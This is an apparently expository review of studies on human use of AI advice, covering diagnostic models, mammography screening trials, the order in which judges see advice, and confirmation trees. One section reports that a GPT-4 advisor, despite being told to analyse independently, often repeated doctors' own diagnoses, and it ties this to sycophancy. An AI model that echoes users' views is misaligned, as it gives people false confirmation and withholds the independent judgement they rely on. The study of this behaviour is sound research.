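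The researchers had trained two models on invented patient records. One learned from equal numbers of patients with each disease. The other learned from data in which about 90% of the patients had dengue, as might happen if a hospital collected its records during an outbreak. This *class imbalance* made the second model diagnose dengue too often. On new patients, the first model was right 82% of the time and the second 73%.

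Participants judged 60 patients with each model, once before seeing its advice and once after. For each model, the researchers picked 30 cases where the advice was right and 30 where it was wrong. Both models were wrong equally often, so any difference in how people used them came from the kind of mistakes each model made.

| | Balanced model | Skewed model |
|---|---|---|
| First answer wrong, advice right: switched to the advice | 55% | 12% |
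| First answer right, advice wrong: kept the first answer | 58% | 75% |

People seem to have noticed that the advice was skewed and stopped following it. As a result, they rejected more of the wrong advice, but also nearly all the right advice.

Even so, advice from the skewed model raised the odds of choosing dengue over a cold by more than half, whereas advice from the balanced model lowered them by about a fifth. Over the session, participants using the skewed model also began to choose dengue more often in their first answers, before seeing any advice on the patient. A plausible explanation is that dengue came up so often in the advice that accepting it only occasionally was enough to shift the total.

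von Felten and colleagues describe this as two biases compounding each other. People tend to neglect *base rates*, meaning how common something is to begin with, and the AI's skew made them neglect the rarity of dengue even more. The evidence for neglect at the start is weaker. In their first answers participants chose dengue less often than a cold, as they should have, and mainly failed to separate colds from influenza.

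The task also makes it hard to say who was being reasonable. The invented records contained as many dengue patients as cold patients, although participants had read that dengue was very rare. Someone who took the instructions seriously would have rejected some dengue diagnoses that the researchers counted as right.

### Explanations, confidence displays and responsibility

An explanation might help people spot wrong advice by letting them check the reasoning. In the used-car experiment, some participants saw a short written explanation of the advice, some saw one verdict based on the photographs and another based on the specifications, and some saw both the explanation and the verdicts.

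| What participants saw | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer only | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| Answer and separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| Answer and explanation | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| Answer, separate verdicts and explanations | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

Accuracy rose by 5.1 points from the first row to the last, but people with the fullest display were no better at telling right advice from wrong. They followed both right and wrong advice more often, and most of the advice was right. If participants had followed advice at random at the rates seen in the first and last rows, accuracy would still have risen by about 4.6 points.

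Showing the separate verdicts made a difference only when they matched. People then followed right advice more often (80% instead of 71%) but caught fewer of the AI's errors (25% instead of 38%). The researchers had arranged for the AI to be equally accurate whether the verdicts matched or not, so agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right. Both verdicts also came from the same model, which makes this another case of people treating opinions that may share errors as independent confirmation.

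These results may explain why the two meta-analyses disagree about explanations. The 2024 meta-analysis found that explanations made no significant difference, while the 2026 one found that they were associated with a larger gain over people alone. If explanations mainly persuade people to follow the AI's advice, they will raise accuracy when the AI is more accurate and lower it when the person is.

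Displays of the AI's confidence made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis either. They have more promise in principle, because confidence can vary from case to case along with the chance of an error. Suppose an AI that is right 75% of the time is right on 90% of the cases it marks as sure and 60% of those it marks as unsure, with equal numbers of each. People who reject wrong advice 1.4 times as readily as right advice, like the used-car participants, would lose a lot of accuracy by overriding it on the sure cases and very little on the unsure ones. Seeing the AI's confidence would let them be more sceptical of its advice on the unsure cases. Mishra and colleagues point to several experiments in which confidence signals did improve people's use of advice, but such signals only work if the AI's confidence tracks its accuracy.

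Making someone answerable for the decision is another way to encourage care. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, randomly assigned licensed physicians in China to four groups and analysed results from 96 of them, 24 per group. Every physician diagnosed ten written cases from a bank of medical licensing questions, saw advice and reasoning from GPT-5.2, and could then revise the diagnosis.

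One group read that they bore full responsibility for the outcome, and another read that they shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers. A third group saw a reminder of accountability when the physician and the AI disagreed, a condition Liu and Wu call dynamic responsibility. The control group received the AI's advice with no statement about responsibility.

| Group | Final accuracy | Gap between confidence and accuracy (0 is best) |
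|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 0.15 |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | 0.19 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | 0.38 |
| Reminder on disagreement | 71.7% | 0.04 |

Full responsibility made no significant difference. Sharing responsibility equally made physicians' confidence match their accuracy much less closely. It may also have lowered their accuracy, although that fall could be due to chance. The reminder improved both their accuracy and how well their confidence matched it.

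The physicians who shared responsibility and those who received the reminder changed their diagnoses about equally often, and more often than the other two groups. They also started with similar accuracy. One of them still finished 22 points ahead of the other, so it must have chosen better cases in which to switch. This is the best evidence in any of these experiments that something helped people tell right advice from wrong.

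The experiment was small and its effect surprisingly large, with more than two extra right answers out of ten compared with the group that shared responsibility. The benefit may have had little to do with responsibility, since any message that interrupts a physician at the moment of disagreement and asks for another look might work as well. Liu and Wu also raise the possibility that physicians who see the message many times a day may stop reading it. Only about six in ten final diagnoses in the control group were right, which is odd given that a model as strong as GPT-5.2 was advising on exam questions. Either the model was wrong on several of the ten cases or the physicians ignored a lot of good advice.

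### Computer marks on mammograms

Radiologists have worked with algorithmic cues for longer than people in most other professions. Early software for *computer-aided detection* marked suspicious spots on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and the radiologist decided whether to call the woman back for further tests. According to *Improved Cancer Detection Using Artificial Intelligence*, American clinics eventually used this software on more than 70% of screening mammograms.

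In a 2003 laboratory test, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD) of interval cancers at prior negative screening mammograms*, 19 radiologists read 120 sets of images with and without the computer's marks. In 31 of the sets, the woman had been given the all-clear but was diagnosed with cancer before her next screening. With the marks, radiologists identified 42.1% of the cancers, up from 32.2%, but they also recalled 23.9% of the women without cancer, up from 16.9%.

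Screening usually finds cancer in about five in every 1,000 women. If the test's figures held in ordinary screening, then for roughly every 2,000 women screened, the marks would help radiologists find one extra cancer and lead them to recall about 140 more healthy women. The software had marked something on 82% of the cancer-free images, so a mark alone was very weak evidence of cancer.

By 2008 there was a debate over whether the marks worked in practice, as Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues reported in *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer*, though they still expected the marks to become an important tool. A large American study of 271 radiologists and 323,973 women found no benefit in 2015. According to *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms through training*, the study's *sensitivity*, the share of cancers that the screening finds,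 was 85.3% with the marks and 87.3% without them. Its *specificity*, the share of women without cancer whom the screening correctly clears, was 91.6% with the marks and 91.4% without. Clinics that used the marks may have differed from those that didn't, so the study can't rule out a small benefit, but it doesn't support the large one that the laboratory test suggested.

### The Swedish screening trial

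Newer software learns what cancer looks like from large collections of images. The first randomised trial of such software in breast screening began in Sweden in April 2021 and assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read in one of two ways. In the standard method, two radiologists read every mammogram, and the second could see the first's assessment. The other method used an AI system called Transpara.

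Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe how the AI method worked:

1. The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of the examinations at each score.
2. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9. Two radiologists read those that scored 10.
3. The radiologists could see the risk score from the start. They first read the images without marks.
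4. For scores of 8 to 10, they then switched on marks showing the suspicious spots.
5. For the 1% of examinations with the highest risk, their instructions were to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) first reported the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) later added the *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years. The number of interval cancers in the table comes from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

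| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The AI method found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and no significant increase in false alarms, which is much better than the results with the early marks.

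The trial mainly tested whether interval cancers would increase, because they show what the screening missed. The researchers had decided in advance that an increase of less than 20% would be acceptable. They observed a 12% decrease, with a plausible range from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase. The trial therefore narrowly met its standard, but it didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers.

The gain in sensitivity is hard to interpret. Sensitivity here is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. The AI method found 76 more at screening, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers found at screening would therefore not otherwise have come to light within two years.

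Some of the extra cancers would have turned up at a later screening, and finding them early may help the women. Others might never have caused harm, in which case finding them leads to needless treatment. Hernström and colleagues have some evidence for the first possibility, because most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes, and there was no increase in the least dangerous type of early growth. Only longer follow-up can show whether fewer women die.

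The trial is also limited as evidence about cues because it changed the whole way of working. The software decided which images received a second reader. Earlier studies of the same system had found 87–90% of screen-detected cancers among the tenth of examinations with the highest scores, so this concentrated the radiologists' attention where it was most useful. The visible score may have made radiologists look harder at some images. The instruction on the top 1%, roughly 530 women, made the AI's advice a default that a radiologist needed a reason to reject. The marks were only one of these changes, and the trial can't isolate their contribution.

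It also had no group in which the AI decided alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, describes a trial that did. In that trial, AI alone found about as many cancers as two radiologists (a ratio of 0.98), and one radiologist working with AI found about 4% more than two radiologists. The difference between AI alone and a radiologist working with AI is small, but each additional cancer matters, and the radiologist may also be needed to limit false alarms.

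The same review includes a Korean study that comes closer to testing a cue. In Korea's programme, one radiologist reads each mammogram, so the AI added to one person's judgement rather than replacing a second reader. Radiologists detected 13.8% more cancers with AI support (5.70 per 1,000 women instead of 5.01), and recalls did not change significantly.

A hospital could isolate the effect of the marks in a system like the Swedish one by withholding them from a random half of the examinations that would have had them, while keeping the risk scores and the rules for second readings the same for everyone. Radiologists already read each image before switching the marks on, so the software could also record their first judgement. The hospital would then know how often the marks changed a radiologist's mind and how often the change was right.

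## Showing algorithmic advice before or after the human judgement

Radiologists in the Swedish trial looked at each mammogram before they switched on the AI's marks, although they could see its risk score from the start. This is close to the judge-first order, which usually works better when a judge has a single human advisor.

If an algorithm is much more accurate than the judge, judging first helps preserve an opinion that deserves little weight. Most researchers who have tested the two orders with algorithms were worried about the opposite problem, that people who see the algorithm's answer first will follow it too readily.

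### History: two early experiments

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested interfaces that make people think before they see an AI's suggestion. They call these *cognitive forcing functions*, a term from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs have the same purpose. Their 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replaced it with a lower-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals and suggested replacing a low-carbohydrate one in the rest.

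Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs:

- They answered first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- They saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.
- They waited 30 seconds for the suggestion to appear.

The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
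|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The forcing designs helped people avoid the AI's errors, but on the meals where the AI was wrong, people using these designs were still much less accurate than people who had no AI. Nor did the designs improve overall accuracy. Judging by the figures, accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% on the meals where the AI was right, and there were three times as many of these as meals where it was wrong.

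This is only weak evidence about order, because Buçinca and colleagues tested judging first as one of three designs and found no significant difference between them. Any brief obstacle to seeing the suggestion might work as well as having people answer first.

Participants found the forcing designs more complex. People who liked and trusted the system more did worse on the meals where the AI was wrong, so asking users which design they prefer could lead a company to pick the worst one for catching errors. On those meals, the forcing designs raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy effortful thinking and from 3% to 6% among everyone else, though the smaller rise could be due to chance.

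In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of order. Nineteen veterinary radiologists each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. The AI gave a confidence level for every finding and put a red triangle beside those it rated at 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw this information along with the X-ray. The other eight completed their diagnoses, then saw the AI's ratings and could revise.

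The researchers took the majority view of 10 to 13 other radiologists as the right answer. The third and fourth rows of the table include only the findings on which the researchers expected radiologists to agree most.

| | AI first | AI second |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI's | 91% | 89% |
| Accuracy, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
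| Images on which the radiologist found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

Radiologists who saw the AI's advice first followed it more, whether it was right or wrong. The AI was 94% accurate overall, so these radiologists were slightly more accurate, but the difference could be due to chance. Accuracy is also a crude measure here because only about 7% of the findings were present. Someone who marked every finding absent would have been right 93% of the time, more often than either group of radiologists.

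The radiologists who judged first hardly used the AI. They changed 70 of their 10,560 answers, and revised only 5% of those that differed from the AI's. Seeing the AI's ratings could therefore have changed their accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points, so their scores are close to what they would have achieved without it. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that they changed so few answers because going back to a finished diagnosis takes mental effort. The long form may also have contributed, since each radiologist had just answered questions about 33 findings.

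Radiologists who judged first took no longer than those who saw the AI's advice first, with both groups averaging about 190 seconds per image. But they gave the AI a lower average rating for speeding up their work, 2.5 out of 7 compared with 4.2. Those who saw the AI first also seemed to take disagreement with it more seriously. When they reported a finding that the AI had not marked, they wanted a colleague's opinion 11% of the time, compared with 6% for those who judged first.

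### Comparing the right answers

When people judge a case before seeing algorithmic advice, each person gives two answers, and analysing the wrong one can make this order look better than it is. In the first experiment in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 people in Spain read witness testimony in three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI system gave the right assessment in the first two cases and, in the third, the opposite of what the testimony suggested.

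One group saw the AI's assessment, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own verdict. The other group gave their own verdict before seeing the assessment. In the third case, 66% of those who judged first gave the right verdict, compared with 37% of those who had already seen the assessment. But this compares unaided judgement with judgement after bad advice.

Those who had judged first then saw the wrong assessment and could confirm or change their own judgement. Only 43% now gave the right answer, compared with 34% of the other group at the same step, a difference that could be due to chance. Judging first did little to protect people from the AI's mistake, but few adopted it completely. Of the 74 people who judged first, 10 ended up with the AI's answer and 32 with "medium".

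When the AI was right, the first answers were misleading in the other direction. Of the people who had seen its assessments, 63% gave the right verdict in both cases, compared with 35% of those who had not yet seen them. A fair comparison of the two orders has to use the answers that both groups gave after seeing the advice.

Two experiments with doctors found more support for judging first. In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, physicians thought aloud as they made diagnoses. They did best when the AI's advice came after their own diagnosis, worse when it came with the clinical information, and worst when they got no advice. Those who judged first processed the clinical information more thoroughly and were better at telling right advice from wrong. Most attempts to improve people's use of AI have not achieved this, and usually make people follow all of its advice more or all of it less.

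The effect of the order may depend on how hard the case is. In *The Devil's Advocate*, 30 experienced rehabilitation doctors diagnosed swallowing disorders from videos, seeing the AI's advice sometimes before and sometimes after making their own judgement. Judging first helped on cases of medium difficulty, but it could reduce accuracy on difficult ones, apparently because doctors resisted advice that contradicted a diagnosis they had already made. Seeing the advice first reduced this resistance, but doctors then risked agreeing with it uncritically on simple cases.

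### Seventy clinicians and a language model

These systems rated fixed lists of findings or recommended an answer. A language model can also discuss a case, so the order can matter in more ways. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested this with 70 American doctors, nearly all specialists in internal medicine.

Each doctor had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, the doctor suggested three possible diagnoses with evidence for and against each, chose a final diagnosis, and named up to three next steps. Other doctors graded the answers on a 19-point scale without knowing who or what had written them.

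The AI was a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. It produced its own analysis of the case, then a table that compared its ideas with the doctor's and criticised each one. The doctor could also discuss the case with it. The researchers assigned the doctors to one of two orders at random:

1. In the AI-first group, 27 doctors pasted the case into the system and read its analysis before answering.
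2. In the AI-second group, 43 doctors answered using ordinary resources such as Google and medical reference sites. They then pasted in the case with their answers, read the AI's response and either kept or revised what they had written.

| | Average score | Gain over no AI (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors without AI | 75% | |
| Doctors with AI second | 82% | 6.8 points (4.0 to 9.6) |
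| Doctors with AI first | 85% | 9.9 points (4.7 to 15) |
| AI alone | 87% | |

Both orders clearly improved on no AI, but the trial did not show which was better. AI first was an estimated 3.0 points better, with a confidence interval from 1.7 points worse to 7.6 points better. Everett and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, so it could easily have missed a real difference of 3. They also based the plan on the number of cases rather than doctors. Each doctor completed about four cases, and answers from the same person tend to be alike, so the trial was probably less sensitive than planned.

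The trial had no separate group without AI, so the 75% baseline is the average of the AI-second group's first answers. That group's gain of 6.8 points therefore includes any benefit from taking a second look at the case. The AI-first group's gain of 9.9 points compares its doctors with different doctors. Doctors who knew that help was coming may also have tried less hard on their first answers. This probably didn't matter much, because doctors without AI had a median score of 74% in an earlier study with the same cases.

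Everett and colleagues also give two figures for the AI alone, 87% in the results and 90% in the abstract. The 90% is probably the median of 89.5%, rounded up, although the doctors' figures beside it in the abstract are averages. On average, the AI alone scored 2 points higher than the AI-first doctors, but the 87% is uncertain because it comes from only 30 of the AI's answers. Neither group of doctors did better than the AI alone.

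The two orders differed most clearly on the final diagnosis and next steps, which Everett and colleagues call clinically actionable decisions. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on these (confidence interval 1.1 to 16), but the groups scored about the same on the evidence for and against each diagnosis. The actionable decisions are the ones that would affect a patient, so a gap of this size would matter if it is real. However, it was one of several secondary comparisons, and the statistical test treated each case as independent. The result is therefore weak grounds for choosing AI first in a hospital, though it is a good reason to run a larger trial.

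Seeing the AI's response also made some answers worse. In the AI-second group, scores on the actionable decisions rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. Nearly all the falls were of a single point. There is no comparable figure for the AI-first group, because those doctors never recorded what they would have decided alone. Some of them may also have made worse decisions because of the AI, so the 8% is not evidence that showing the AI's response second is riskier.

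The AI-first doctors spent an average of 631 seconds on each case and the AI-second doctors 688, a difference that could be due to chance. Six AI-second doctors had not followed the instructions, for example by pasting in the case without their answers. Excluding them raised the AI-second average to 723 seconds and made the difference significant, so judging first probably added about a minute and a half per case. The order made little difference to how much the doctors liked the system, and over 95% of both groups enjoyed working with it.

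### When the AI sees the judge's answer first

The AI was explicitly instructed to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers. But Everett and colleagues noticed in the transcripts that, in the AI-second group, its analysis often resembled what the doctor had just written.

To check this, the researchers took 29 analyses that the AI produced after receiving a doctor's answers and 29 that it produced from the case alone, all on the same two cases. They counted how often the AI's list included everything that a doctor in the AI-second group had suggested before seeing it.

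| The AI's analysis included | AI had the doctor's answers | AI had only the case |
|---|---|---|
| All three of the doctor's diagnoses | 48% | 3% |
| All of the doctor's next steps | 52% | 24% |

The right-hand column shows how much overlap to expect when doctor and AI work independently. When the AI had seen the doctor's answers, it repeated all three diagnoses in 14 of 29 analyses, compared with 1 when the two worked independently. The sample is small and the researchers chose the comparison after the trial, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

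The AI could list five diagnoses, so it could repeat the doctor's three and still add two of its own. Even so, the doctor received fewer new ideas, and some of the AI's agreement was worthless as confirmation. Almost all the doctors in both groups reported that the AI's recommendations made them more confident in their diagnoses. In the AI-second group, some of that confidence probably came from seeing the AI repeat their own ideas.

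Human advisors also shift their advice towards a number that the judge mentions when asking for it. Everett and colleagues link the AI's behaviour to *sycophancy*, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. They attribute this tendency to training in which people rate the model's answers, because people tend to rate agreement highly. Part of the AI's behaviour may have a simpler explanation, since a language model bases its answer on all the text it receives, which here included the doctor's diagnoses.

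The AI-second doctors judged first, but the advice they received was no longer fully independent of their judgements, so the trial probably understates the benefit of judging first. The experiment on X-rays of dogs did not have this problem, because its AI rated the images without access to the radiologists' answers.

The problem is easy to avoid. The software can have the AI analyse the case from the original material alone, store the result, and reveal it after the judge has answered. A separate conversation can then compare the two sets of answers. Someone using an ordinary chatbot can get much the same benefit by asking about the case in a new conversation, without mentioning their own view. Mentioning it and telling the model to ignore it is a poor substitute, as the transcripts show.

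### AI summaries above the reviews

Many people now get AI advice from a summary at the top of a page, above the search results or customer reviews it condenses. In Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), *First Impressions*, 278 people rated four products from Amazon, including a camera and a dog leash, as if buying them for a friend. After reading the product description, half saw an AI summary of customer reviews and then four actual reviews. The other half saw the reviews first. The researchers rewrote the summaries to make positive and negative versions, so the summary and the reviews sometimes conflicted.

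People rated each product on a five-point scale after every step. An AI summary moved their ratings in its direction by an average of about 0.9 points when it came before the reviews and about 0.4 points when it came after them. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. Negative summaries had more effect than positive ones, especially when they came first.

When the summary and the reviews conflicted, people sided more with the reviews. They also underestimated how much the summaries influenced them. They ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews in about 16% of cases, but it moved their ratings further than the reviews did in about 28%.

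The study measures influence rather than accuracy, because there is no right answer to how someone should feel about a dog leash. So it can't show whether placing the summary first improves people's judgements. A person who has just read several reviews may reasonably learn little from a summary of similar material. But a real summary draws on far more than four customers, so people who side with the reviews may be giving too much weight to a few vivid stories. The rewritten summaries were also more one-sided than real ones tend to be, which probably made conflicts with the reviews more obvious.

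The effect of placement is likely to be larger on a real website than in the experiment. Participants had to see both sources, so the reviews could correct their first impression. On a website, someone can read the summary at the top of the page and leave without reading the reviews.

### Whether following a better advisor is a bias

When people see an AI's answer before making their own judgement and then follow it, researchers often call this *anchoring bias*. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, objects to the term because the classic demonstrations of anchoring use uninformative numbers, such as the result of a rigged wheel. An AI's answer usually contains information, and using it is sensible.

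Collins's main example is a pair of experiments that Rastogi and colleagues published in 2022. Online workers predicted whether students would pass a class, with help from an AI. The researchers told them that the AI was 85% accurate and chose 15 practice questions to match that figure. In the main task, they reversed eight of its 36 predictions, which lowered its accuracy to 58%. Workers with 25 seconds per question followed the reversed predictions less often than workers with 10 seconds, which the researchers took as evidence that more time reduces anchoring.

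Collins argues that the workers behaved reasonably. The experimenters' statement and the 15 examples supporting it gave them good reason to expect the AI to be right most of the time. In the second experiment, people without AI were more accurate on the questions where the AI was wrong, which Rastogi and colleagues attributed to anchoring. But people with AI were more accurate where it was right. The only way to avoid the harm is to ignore the AI completely, which also removes the benefit. Across the conditions, whatever made people reject more wrong predictions also made them reject more right ones.

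In most tasks the AI is better than the person, so Collins thinks the usual problem is too little anchoring. Data from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* offer some support. People who could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 points did about as well as the model, while people who could change 10 forecasts as much as they liked did worse.

Raees and Papangelis have a stricter view of using advice well. They regard accepting every decision of an accurate system as mere compliance, even if the person scores well, because that person would accept wrong decisions just as readily. They are right that accuracy alone can hide this, but that doesn't make compliance a mistake for someone who only wants the most accurate answer. It is a failure if the organisation employs the person to catch the AI's errors, because a judge who always complies catches none.

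Comparing the two orders of presentation provides a partial test of bias. A judge who used information perfectly would give the same answer in either order, so the radiologists' results show that at least one group used the AI badly. Based on the overall weight given to the AI's advice, the group that judged first seems to have used it worse. When their answers differed from those of the AI, which was more accurate than they were, they kept their own 95% of the time, and Collins's complaint fits them well.

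But the radiologists who saw the AI first also responded to its red triangles, which appeared at 60% confidence and added almost no information. They reported 20% of the findings rated just below 60% and 48% of those rated just above it. The other group, who made nearly all their decisions before seeing the triangles, reported 25% and 40%. A finding rated at 59% is almost as likely to be present as one rated at 60%, and the confidence figures were on the screen, so the first group's larger jump looks like a real bias. The radiologists could therefore have been giving the AI too little weight overall and its triangles too much.

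### When to use each order

Seeing the AI first helps people when the AI is right and hurts them when it is wrong, so the better order depends on how often it is right. If AI first raises accuracy by $a$ points on the cases where the AI is right and lowers it by $b$ points on the others, it is better overall when the AI's accuracy is above

$$\frac{b}{a+b}$$

For the radiologists, on the findings they were most likely to agree about, $a$ was 2 and $b$ was 4, which gives a threshold of 67%. For the people choosing ingredients, $a$ was about 5 and $b$ was 19, so the threshold was roughly 80%. The AI advising them was right 75% of the time, which is close enough to the threshold to explain why the forcing designs made no overall difference. Both thresholds are rough because small changes in $a$ or $b$ would shift them a good deal, and the second comes from three forcing designs combined. Someone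 planning to use an AI could run a small pilot to estimate $a$ and $b$ for their own task.

Showing the AI's advice first is therefore better when tests on similar cases have shown that the AI is well above the threshold and the judge has little to add. It also suits minor decisions, where a judge who has already decided is unlikely to reconsider. In the experiment on X-rays, radiologists reported 76% of the marked findings that were not critical to the animal's health when they saw the AI's marks first, and 65% when they judged first. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%, so the order made little difference where mistakes were most dangerous.

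Experiments with teams fit the same pattern. In *Timing of Algorithmic Advice*, teams made better predictions when they received an algorithm's advice early, because they adopted it more readily. They also put less effort into working out the problem together, and early advice from a poor algorithm made their performance worse. In *It Depends on the Timing*, teams developing a new product made better decisions when a chatbot gave them critical information in the first half of the task rather than the second. The chatbot supplied facts needed for the decision, and people should have such facts before they form a view, whether they see recommendations before or after.

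Having people judge before they see the AI's advice is better when nobody has tested the AI on cases like the current ones, or when its accuracy may have changed. It is also better when they have information the AI lacks, such as what a patient looks like in the room, because seeing the AI's answer first may keep them from weighing that information properly. Judging first also gives the organisation a record of unaided judgements, which it needs to find out how often the AI changes a decision for the worse or whether staff are losing skill.

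These benefits depend on the judge reconsidering. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes a procedure in which accountants must record an estimate, the evidence for it and their confidence before they see a language model's output. It leaves open whether this reduces harmful reliance on the model or strengthens a wrong first answer. Both are plausible, since people choosing ingredients followed fewer wrong suggestions when they had to stop and think, while radiologists who judged first rarely changed their judgements.

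An organisation that has people judge before seeing the AI's advice should therefore add a step for cases where the two disagree. Fogliato and colleagues suggest asking radiologists to write down their reasons when they reject a confident AI rating on a critical finding, or requiring a second radiologist's opinion. They propose this for when the AI's rating is shown first, but it would work the same way when the radiologist answers first. Among the licensed physicians in China, a reminder of accountability when doctor and AI disagreed improved diagnoses considerably, although that experiment was small. None of these studies combined such a prompt with an AI that works out its answer without seeing the judge's.

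## Combining judgements without showing the cue

If people use good advice badly, an organisation can stop showing it to them, collect their answers and the AI's separately, and combine the two by a rule. People then have no advice to discount or copy, and don't have to work out whether the AI is right in each case.

For numerical estimates, the simplest rule is to average them. In every calorie experiment, averaging did better than the students who saw other people's guesses. If the AI is much more accurate than the person, the rule has to give the AI's estimate more weight, and working out how much requires past results.

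The usual rule for combining choices is a majority vote. If one person and one AI disagree on a yes-or-no question, the vote is tied and the rule needs a tiebreaker, such as a third vote. Three people can always produce a majority on such a question, but that takes at least two people's time on every case.

The *hybrid confirmation tree*, which Andersen, Analytis and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Confirmation trees*, asks for the third answer only when it could matter:

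1. A person and an AI answer independently.
2. If they agree, their answer is final.
3. If they disagree, a second person answers without seeing the AI's advice, and that answer is final.

The outcome is the same as a majority vote of two people and an AI, so the people overrule the AI only when both disagree with it.

### The tree compared with advice

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the tree with showing people the AI's advice. It used 10 datasets from earlier experiments, with over 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. In one experiment dermatologists diagnosed skin cancer, and in another online participants tried to spot deepfake videos. Each dataset included judgements made with and without AI advice.

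The researchers paired up people who had answered the same case without advice, added the AI's answer, and worked out how often the tree would have been right. The tree was more accurate than people with advice in all 10 datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled advantage of 4.45 points. In four datasets, the difference could have been due to chance.

Nobody used the tree in these experiments, and the people who answered didn't know their answers would settle disputes. A real tie-breaker who knows that a colleague and an AI disagree might try harder, or might try to guess which answer came from the AI.

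Four of the datasets also included a total of 16 displays with AI explanations. The tree did better than 11 of them, about as well as two and worse than three. Three of the 11 were easy to beat because they highlighted words or showed similar examples without giving the AI's answer.

### Why the tree did better

Across the 10 datasets, the AI was right in 77% of cases, and a person working alone disagreed with it in about a third of cases. The table shows how often each method reached the right answer when the two disagreed.

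| | AI right, first person wrong (21% of all cases) | AI wrong, first person right (13% of all cases) |
|---|---|---|
| The same person, after seeing the advice | 34% | 80% |
| A second person, as tie-breaker | 71% | 47% |

Showing the advice corrected a wrong answer in about 7.1% of all cases (0.21 × 0.34) and made a right answer wrong in 2.6% (0.13 × 0.20), a net gain of about 4.5 points over the person alone. By the same calculation, the tree gained 14.9 points and lost 6.9, a net gain of 8.0. The difference between the two methods, about 3.5 points, is a little smaller than the pooled 4.45, probably because these percentages are averages over very different datasets.

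Always siding with the AI would also have gained 21 − 13 = 8 points, so on these averages the tree was about as accurate as the AI by itself. It outperformed people with advice because those people had already chosen an answer and mostly kept it, right or wrong, while the tie-breaker had no earlier answer. Tie-breakers were much worse at stopping the AI's mistakes, but disagreements in which the AI was right were more common.

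### A signal detection model of taking advice

Berger and colleagues explain these results with *signal detection theory*, which psychologists also use to study people listening for a faint tone. Listeners can differ in how well they tell the tone from background noise and, separately, in how readily they report hearing one. Judges can likewise differ in how well they tell right advice from wrong and in how readily they take advice of any kind.

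The model uses only cases where the judge first disagreed with the AI. Call the share of right advice that the judge then adopts $H$, and the share of wrong advice $F$. The judge's ability to tell them apart, $d'$, and reluctance to take advice, $c$, are

$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

where $z$ turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A $d'$ of 0 means the judge adopts right and wrong advice equally often. A positive $c$ means the judge tends to reject advice, and a negative one that the judge tends to accept it.

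With $H$ at 34% and $F$ at 20%, $d'$ is 0.43 and $c$ is 0.63, so the judges were poor at telling right advice from wrong and quite reluctant to take either. Tie-breakers sided with the AI in 71% of the disputes where it was right and 53% of those where it was wrong, which gives a $d'$ of 0.48 and a $c$ of −0.31. These figures are rough because they treat averages over many people as if they described one person. But they suggest that tie-breakers were hardly better than advised judges at telling when the AI was right, and that most of the tree's advantage came from removing the judges' reluctance to take advice.

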